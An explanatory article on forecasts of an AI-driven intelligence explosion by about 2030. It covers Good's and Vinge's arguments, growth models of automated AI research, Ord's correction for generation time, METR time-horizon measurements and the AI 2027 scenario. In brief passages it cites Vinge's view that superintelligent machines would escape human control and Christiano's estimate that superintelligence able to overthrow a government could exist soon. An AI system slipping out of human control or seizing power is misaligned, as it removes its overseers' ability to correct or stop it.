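# Predictions of a brief AI-driven singularity by about 2030 and rapid social transformation after it

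## What is being predicted

AI companies already use their own systems to help build the next ones. Some researchers and commentators expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, with each generation building a better one. They predict that after a brief period of extremely fast progress, the economy and society will change fundamentally. Many of them give a date of 2030 or earlier. Such an event is usually called "the singularity", a term that is decades older than today's AI and that writers use in different senses.

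The prediction joins five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. AI takes over AI research, meaning the work of designing, training and testing AI systems.
2. Progress then accelerates itself, because better systems do better research and so produce still better systems.
3. This phase is short. It lasts months or a few years, not decades.
4. The economy and society change fundamentally soon afterwards.
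5. All of this happens by about 2030.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building AI themselves. It may be fast or slow, and the fast case is called an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies that are trying to automate AI research.

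### How developers build and measure AI systems

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first have the network predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and a training program adjusts the numbers after each attempt to improve the predictions. They later use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a problem, such as writing a piece of code. An automatic check marks which attempts succeeded, and the training program makes the successful approaches more likely. Chan and colleagues credit much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, which works best where checking is quick and reliable. A large training run can take three months or more.

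Developers can build a better model by using more computing power ("compute") or by finding better methods. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that achieve the same performance with less compute. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that doubles its chips while its algorithms become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

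New chips and data centers take years to manufacture and build, whereas a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. Much of the debate is therefore about a software-only explosion, in which AI would improve rapidly through better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed.

An AI agent is a model inside a program that lets it take actions such as running code. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question, an agent can read the result of each action, decide what to try next and continue for many steps until it finishes a task.

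The most widely quoted measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The chance is high for short tasks and low for long ones. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

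A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete about half the time, not how long it works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The two hours are the time the task would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, with clear instructions and a clear test of success. METR (2026) warns against reading the numbers as precise or general. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work.

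### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the prediction goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good expected this to transform society in an unimaginable way.

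In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out a step that Good left implicit. If people designed the first such machine, and it is better at design than people are, then it can design something better than itself. Chalmers also listed the argument's assumptions, above all that intelligence is a single quantity by which systems can be ranked.

A larger gap in Good's argument is that it does not establish how much or how quickly machines would improve. His steps support a series of ever better machines, but such a series can still level off. If each machine improved on the last by only half the previous margin, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first improvement. Good also starts from a machine that outdoes everyone at everything, while the present debate is mostly about systems skilled at AI research. Those systems could arrive sooner, and their consequences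 are less clear.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which his colleague John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technology that people would never properly absorb.

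Vinge's main addition to Good's argument was the idea of a limit to foresight. People can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that minds doing the same at far higher speed would open a gap like the one between humans and other animals, and that human models of the future would stop working. He also doubted that Good's docile machine was possible, because a machine that intelligent would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology could also lead to the same point. He admitted that he had only analogies for what life would be like afterwards.

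In its social sense, "singularity" means a period of technological change too fast for people to foresee or steer. Because this definition includes social upheaval, showing that AI can improve itself may seem to show that society will be transformed as well, but that claim needs a separate argument.

In mathematics, by contrast, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Chalmers quotes an example that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 1996. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings, which is called a finite-time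 singularity. Physical limits rule out literal infinity, as Chalmers points out, but a process could follow such a curve far beyond human ability before it flattened. Change could also become too fast for humans to foresee without any quantity becoming infinite.

People often conflate artificial general intelligence (AGI) with superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work, while superintelligence means AI that is better than the best human experts in every field of that work. Some writers set a higher bar. Chalmers, for example, defines superintelligence as AI that is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Automating AI research may require neither AGI nor superintelligence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore forecast two separate milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is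 an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

### How one claim can hold while the next fails

AI could take over AI research without progress speeding up. Discoveries tend to become harder as a field matures. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labor. If a company hands all its research to AI, and each advance makes the automated workforce 10% more productive but the next advance takes 20% more work, progress slows down despite full automation. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, makes the same distinction when weighing recent evidence in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He became much more confident that full automation is near,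 but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow, partly because a larger AI workforce might still have to wait for scarce computing power to run its experiments.

AI progress could accelerate slowly. If its pace rose by 10% a year, progress would be only about twice as fast after seven years. Acceleration could be roughly this slow if each round of improvement had to wait for new chips and data centers.

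Even a short and dramatic intelligence explosion could leave daily life much the same for some time. A superintelligent system might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see its effects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, makes this point about the company's own goal, noting that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently for an explosion, but they also allow that superhuman AI may not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

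The predicted date could be wrong even if the rest of the prediction is right. Chalmers, Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil could all be right about the mechanism, but their timelines conflict. Chalmers defended the argument for an intelligence explosion on a scale of centuries, and wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030.

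Social change does not depend on an explosion, either. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI were to stop improving at its mid-2026 level, because businesses have only begun to use existing AI. But the full prediction requires all five claims to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the full prediction has about a 33% chance.

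### AI in late 2026 and the main positions

AI agents now do a large part of the technical work at the companies that make them. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems write most of those companies' code. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, time horizons were doubling roughly every four months, and METR had put that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that those skills were getting harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI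 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Progress is uneven, however, and Epoch AI found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models' judgment is improving more slowly. When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday research is also messier than a benchmark, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as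 those OpenAI records in its own work.

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what comes next. Those who expect runaway self-improvement soon, including Lifland and colleagues, think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 and that an intelligence explosion will follow. Others expect AI to do a growing share of its own research without a runaway, because harder problems, limited computing power and slow experiments will offset the gains. Still others expect AI to advance quickly but the economy to change slowly, because businesses, regulators and physical industry will need time to adapt.

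## How a self-improvement loop speeds up, holds steady or fades

In automated AI research, better AI supplies more research labor, but each further improvement becomes harder to find. Economists modeled both effects long before anyone tried to automate AI research, and people who study intelligence explosions now use a version of those models. In that version, the outcome depends on one number, the growth exponent p. Progress speeds up if p is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if p is exactly 1, and fades if p is below 1.

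### The standard model

In the model, A is the efficiency of AI algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power, A doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest measuring A by the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On that measure, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

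The economist Charles Jones published the underlying equation in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it as a growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ ÷ A^β

L is the amount of research labor, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the losses when researchers repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29% if research labor stays the same.

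If the team stays the same size, A's growth rate therefore keeps falling. To keep A growing at a steady rate, the team must grow too, so that the rise in L^λ offsets the rise in A^β. If labor grows by g% a year, A's annual growth rate settles at λ/β times g%. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* defines r the same way, with outputs growing at r times g% when research inputs grow at g%.

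Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

The left side is the speed at which A increases, and k combines the constants. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is also exactly when r is above 1.

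If r is 2 and no research is duplicated, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the AI workforce, so the new one takes only 71% as long. If r is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last. The workforce has still only doubled, so the work takes twice as long, and progress fades even though AI does all the research.

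Either r or p can indicate whether automated research would accelerate, but working out how fast from r also requires a separate estimate of duplication (λ). Without duplication, an r of 2 corresponds to a p of 1.5. If duplication is so heavy that twice as many researchers make progress only 15% faster (λ = 0.2), the same r corresponds to a p of only 1.1. The notation can be confusing because some papers, including the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), write r for the exponent p.

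The model also includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence. Ord calls its result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could work on making themselves more intelligent as well as cheaper to run.

### From the exponent to a date

When p is above 1, each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. If A starts out growing at rate g, it reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1) × g) years. A doubling time of one year corresponds to a g of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), so the finite-time singularity is 2.9 years away at p = 1.5 and 14.4 years away at p = 1.1. The table shows the results for several exponents, all starting from a doubling time of one year.

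| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years until A has grown 1,024-fold | Years until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 89 | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 14.4 | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Crossing the threshold at p = 1 changes little at first. The first doubling takes about a year whether p is 0.9 or 1.1, but a thousandfold gain takes 14 years at 0.9 and 7 at 1.1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) noticed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent falls towards 1, and vanishes only when the exponent reaches 1.

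The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the pace of this improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once artificial talent equalled human talent, the cost would halve every two years, and the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would speed up the improvement further. The date of the singularity depended on spending. If one year's budget could buy, at the starting prices, AI equal to the whole human computer science community, the equations reached infinity after 4.62 years. A tenth of that budget gave 11.11 years and a hundredth gave 21.51, so spending 100 times less made the wait less than five times as long.

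Ord summarizes the idea with the same series as Yudkowsky's 1996 example, in which successive doublings of computer speed take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. This series corresponds to p = 2.

Solomonoff did not expect infinite growth, writing that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid. He thought the weakest assumption in his own equations was that computing would keep getting cheaper, since that had required a radically new technology each time. He still thought it very likely that the artificial community would grow at least a hundredfold before the equations failed.

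Some growth economists reject any exponent above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, objects that a simplified model can still be useful if it describes current growth well until something it leaves out takes over. His survey includes the economist Michael Kremer's model of world population, in which more people produce more inventions and more inventions feed more people. The population's growth rate therefore rises with its size, and the equation ends in a singularity. According to Ord, population growth roughly followed that pattern over the last million years. It then departed from the pattern in the 1970s.

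### Why the exponent can change

In the table, p is constant, but in practice it depends on how AI research works at the time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break it into links. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. The strength of each link is the percentage change in its output that follows from a 1% change in its input. Multiplying these strengths gives the strength of the loop. Adding the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation, gives p.

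Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so p is 0.9 and progress fades. If AI then becomes better at choosing experiments and the research speedup rises to 0.75%, p becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates. Progress would fade again if the AI researchers later had to wait for chips and the speedup fell back. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish acceleration at one moment from acceleration that lasts. In a research note on the paper for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham say the effect of capability on the pace of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link in the loop.

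Whitfill and Cunningham also argue that the term "recursive self-improvement" causes much confusion. Some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A company can truthfully report self-improvement in the first sense even when its p is well below 1.

The standard model also assumes that λ is constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test one improvement before they can start on the next. AI research is limited in the same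 way. Many computations cannot start until earlier ones finish, and extra researchers help only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can combine their results.

In Trammell's analysis, how much this matters depends on how fast the methods for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep pace with the growing AI workforce, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

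Trammell still expects that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training. But this gain comes only once, and Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how quickly coordination improves afterwards.

### Ord's correction

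Trammell's engineers have to finish one round of work before they start the next, but the equation dA/dt = k × A^p assumes that every improvement, however small, feeds back into research at once. In reality, a company has to finish a better model before that model can help build its successor. Ord thinks the generation time, which is the time for one full turn of the loop, determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible at all.

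Suppose that each round takes three months and adds A² to A, so that an A of 1 becomes 2, then 6, then 42. In the corresponding continuous equation, with p = 2, A reaches infinity after three months. In the round-by-round version, A has only doubled by then, and it reaches 1,806 after a year and about 10^52 after two years. This growth is much faster than exponential, but A remains finite at every date.

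Ord's theorem covers the general case, in which the rounds can become shorter. A reaches infinity by a definite date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds, added together, exceed every finite number.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can take place before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed it, however many rounds take place. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and A passes any given level before then.

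A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met, as two of Ord's cases show. In one, the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Each round multiplies A by 2^A, so A goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, grows without limit. The third and fourth terms together add more than ½, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. A thousand rounds take 7.5 years, and a billion take 21.3 years.

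In the other case, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n. The nth round adds 1/n to A, so each round adds less than the last. The infinitely many rounds take about 100.6 years in total, but the sum of their gains, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, has no limit, so there is a singularity. A gains only about 516 in the first century, then passes every finite number in the remaining seven months.

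Of the two processes, the one without a singularity is by far the more dramatic over any period that matters to people. So whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how disruptive it would be. Ord makes a related point about danger, noting that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Solomonoff's series passes Ord's test because each round takes half as long as the one before. To keep to that schedule, the tenth doubling of computer speed would have to take less than a day and a half and the twentieth two minutes, including the time to design and manufacture the chips. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the program around a model may take seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced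 chip-making machines could take decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slower loops also continued.

The continuous equation remains a reasonable approximation as long as a doubling takes much longer than a round. In the table's example with p = 1.5, the fifth doubling starts a little over two years in, and it and all later doublings take less than three months. If a large training run still takes about three months, the equation becomes unreliable around then, when A has grown only 16-fold. At p = 1.1, this happens after nearly eleven years and a millionfold gain. Ord's correction therefore matters most for the forecasts with the earliest and steepest explosions.

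Doubling time differs from generation time because it also depends on how much each round achieves. In the example with three-month rounds, A doubles in three months during the first round and about every 17 days during the fourth, although each round still takes three months. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but growth can lead to a singularity only if the generation time also shrinks.

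### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation with a fixed exponent, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity, but only because the equation uses powers of A. Moravec found that multiplying A by its own logarithm in the equation, with a constant added, gives growth that is far faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If the logarithmic factor is squared, the singularity returns.

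A logarithm could arise naturally if, as in Ord's example, AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's output rises with the logarithm of their number. In the continuous equation, such cases fall within a narrow band between exponential growth and a singularity. If research instead proceeds in rounds that cannot become arbitrarily short, all faster-than-exponential growth falls within that band.

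Ord calculates that if AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, growth would keep accelerating but never reach infinity. Many readers of the economic models would nevertheless conclude from those first three months that a singularity was coming.

### Why measurements cannot settle the question

Both of Ord's conditions concern sums over infinitely many rounds, but any record of AI progress covers only finitely many, and growth can speed up or slow down after the record ends. So no set of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity without a strong assumption about the shape of the whole curve.

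Even if the simple equation holds, it would take very precise data to tell exponential growth from growth that leads to a singularity. If A starts with a doubling time of one year, exponential growth multiplies it by 4 in two years. With p = 1.05, which leads to a singularity after 29 years, A is multiplied by 4.2 in the same two years. Measurements of AI ability, such as METR's time horizons with their wide confidence intervals, are nowhere near accurate enough to detect that difference.

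Ord still treats a current value of p above 1 as evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as evidence against one, but he would also track whether p is rising and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. The limits of measurement matter less than they may seem to for a forecast about 2030, because the forecast depends on how far progress gets in the next few years, and a singularity decades away has little bearing on that.

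A different kind of error comes from the choice of measure, which can make the same progress look steady or exponential. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so a claim that AI progress is exponential, or faster, may depend as much on the scale chosen as on the AI.

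Switching between a linear and a logarithmic scale cannot create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But a singularity can disappear when the same progress is measured on a scale with a maximum. Suppose an AI system fails on 4% of tasks one year, then on 3%, 2%, 1% and finally none. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity, but the success rate rises by just one percentage point each year until it reaches 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for a singularity that comes from the way of measuring rather than from the thing measured.

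Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's test would mean that an AI could complete tasks like those tested, however long, with perfect reliability. But it could still be poor at skills the test leaves out, such as learning continually from experience, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

The same caution applies to A itself, because efficiency could in principle increase enormously without AI becoming good at everything. Ord points out that in fields with no automatic check for training, even unlimited computing power might not bring a model up to human level.

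## The case for runaway self-improvement by about 2030

People who expect runaway self-improvement by about 2030 think AI research has plenty of automatic checks, which would make Ord's doubt about fields without them matter much less. They expect AI systems to match the best human AI researchers soon, and they think existing data centers could run millions of copies. Those copies would improve AI so quickly that several years of progress would fit into about one. The resulting systems would no longer have the weaknesses that today's models still have in most other kinds of work.

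### Mathematics as a preview

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel had based his doubts mainly on models' inability to keep learning on the job, as a new employee does. That December, Patel (2025) questioned predictions that human-level AI would arrive soon, noting that AI companies were buying practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that the companies were wasting their effort if models were about to learn such things by themselves, and that human-level AI was not close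 if they weren't.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still grants that AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, OpenAI's model of 2026, can solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, but it cannot edit his videos. However, he now thinks a runaway can begin without broad ability, as long as AI is very good at AI research, which can then supply the missing abilities.

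Progress in mathematics did the most to persuade Patel. In 2023, he says, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2026 they were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. By the autumn an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel had once asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had read so much never connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries, which they now do routinely in mathematics.

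AI has done best where results are easy to check, such as in finding counterexamples. Ord sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees, but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so inventing group theory was worth more to them than settling any number of conjectures, whereas AI companies will use any trick that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody can explain it. He says deep learning has needed little new theory in a decade and a half.

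Persistence gets results in a field like that. A thousand published techniques make nearly half a million pairs, far more than human researchers would have the patience to try. An AI system that knows all thousand could test each promising pair on a small model and build on the ones that help.

Patel's historical example is the transformer, the network design published in 2017 that nearly all of today's language models depend on. Earlier designs read a text one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the last. The transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which relates each word directly to the others, so chips can process a whole passage at once. Many researchers had seen before 2017 that attention could do this. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, one of the field's most valuable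 discoveries required no deep new theory, only a combination of existing ideas, and there may be more discoveries of this kind to make.

This looks easier in hindsight than it was, since Douglas knows which pieces fit. Chan and colleagues mention, in another context, that the transformer brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when they train with little. An automated search that tested ideas only on small models might therefore have tried the transformer and rejected it.

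The date follows from two estimates. Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He then expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as AI made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which OpenAI released about six years apart, in 2020 and 2026. If the first step takes two years from November 2026 and the second takes one more, both are complete by late 2029.

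### A workforce of millions

Patel's compressed year requires a huge amount of research labor. Chan and colleagues estimate how much one company could supply by comparing the text its chips can generate with the text an AI model produces in a day's research. Models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. So the calculation is

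10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers,

or 20 million. The figure of 500,000 could be about ten times too high or too low, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that an AI with expert-level research skills needs no more computing power to run than today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity, much of which serves customers, although a tenth of that capacity would still run two million AI researchers by the central estimate. More seriously, it treats an attempt at a day-long task as a day of expert work. Chips used to run the AI researchers would also be unavailable for their experiments. The estimate therefore shows that labor would be plentiful, but not how much faster research would go.

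Better software would then enlarge this workforce without any new chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, partly because of better hardware. If software alone kept up the slower rate, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in about two years, or in eight months at the faster rate. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

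The paper uses the standard model and an earlier study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three subfields of AI to estimate whether such growth would outrun the rising difficulty of research. Their central estimates of the returns to research effort, r, lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, although two of the three 90% ranges extend below it. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

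This calculation looks optimistic for two reasons. First, after two doublings in eight months, the third would take only 2.6 months, less time than a large training run, so Ord's correction for generation time would already apply. Chan and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, but do not know how much these would help. Second, λ is surprisingly high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, even though λ is supposed to account for losses from duplicated work. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but increases the time needed to reach a tenfold pace to about 32 months. If companies fully automated AI research at the end of 2027, progress would reach a tenfold pace by about May 2029 with the original exponents, or about August 2030 with the halved ones.

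Three other things could slow the loop, and Chan and colleagues have a possible answer to each:

- **Computing power for experiments.** If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the available data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and may learn to do this better.
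- **Training data.** From 2028 the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the current pace. In mathematics and coding, models already learn from their own attempts instead, and AI research offers similar opportunities.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** These need not prevent an explosion if companies automate the other tasks fast enough, according to a model by Davidson and colleagues that includes hardware research as well as software.

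The paper calls this evidence preliminary and mixed, and concludes that a software-driven explosion is possible, but does not say that one is likely by 2030. It also says that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to make the loop sustain itself, though newer systems are probably approaching that level. METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic supports the same conclusion.

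### From coding agents to superintelligence

The best-known account of the whole sequence is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had tried to write such a story before. He told Patel in 2025 that he had worked forward step by step from the time of writing to 2027, when the automation of research was starting to take off in the story. He was so unsure what would happen next that he deleted the last chapter and published the rest.

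In *AI 2027*, AI companies first build agents that are extremely good at writing code. Because AI research consists largely of writing and running code, the agents speed it up, then begin to lead it, and take it over completely during 2027. Each generation of AI then builds the next, until one is superintelligent.

In the last stage of the scenario, AI progresses from the first to the second of two milestones that Lifland and colleagues forecast. They call these the "superhuman AI researcher" and the "top-expert-dominating AI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). The scenario's central claim is that the first would quickly build the second.

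Kokotajlo explained why in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published in late November. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 or 2029 as the alternatives. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. Current weaknesses, such as the enormous amount of data models need to learn something, would "melt away" fairly quickly, leaving AI that learns flexibly from all sorts of experience. Patel had once treated this kind of learning as something AI companies would have to achieve before superintelligence was near, whereas Kokotajlo thinks automated researchers would achieve it for them.

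Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion within three years at over 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who argued the other side, puts it at 10–20%. Erdil attributes most of the gap to disagreement over whether better AI can keep getting more out of a fixed stock of chips and data for long enough to produce about ten years of progress in six months.

Others who expect a runaway differ over how soon it will come. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless companies slow down. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

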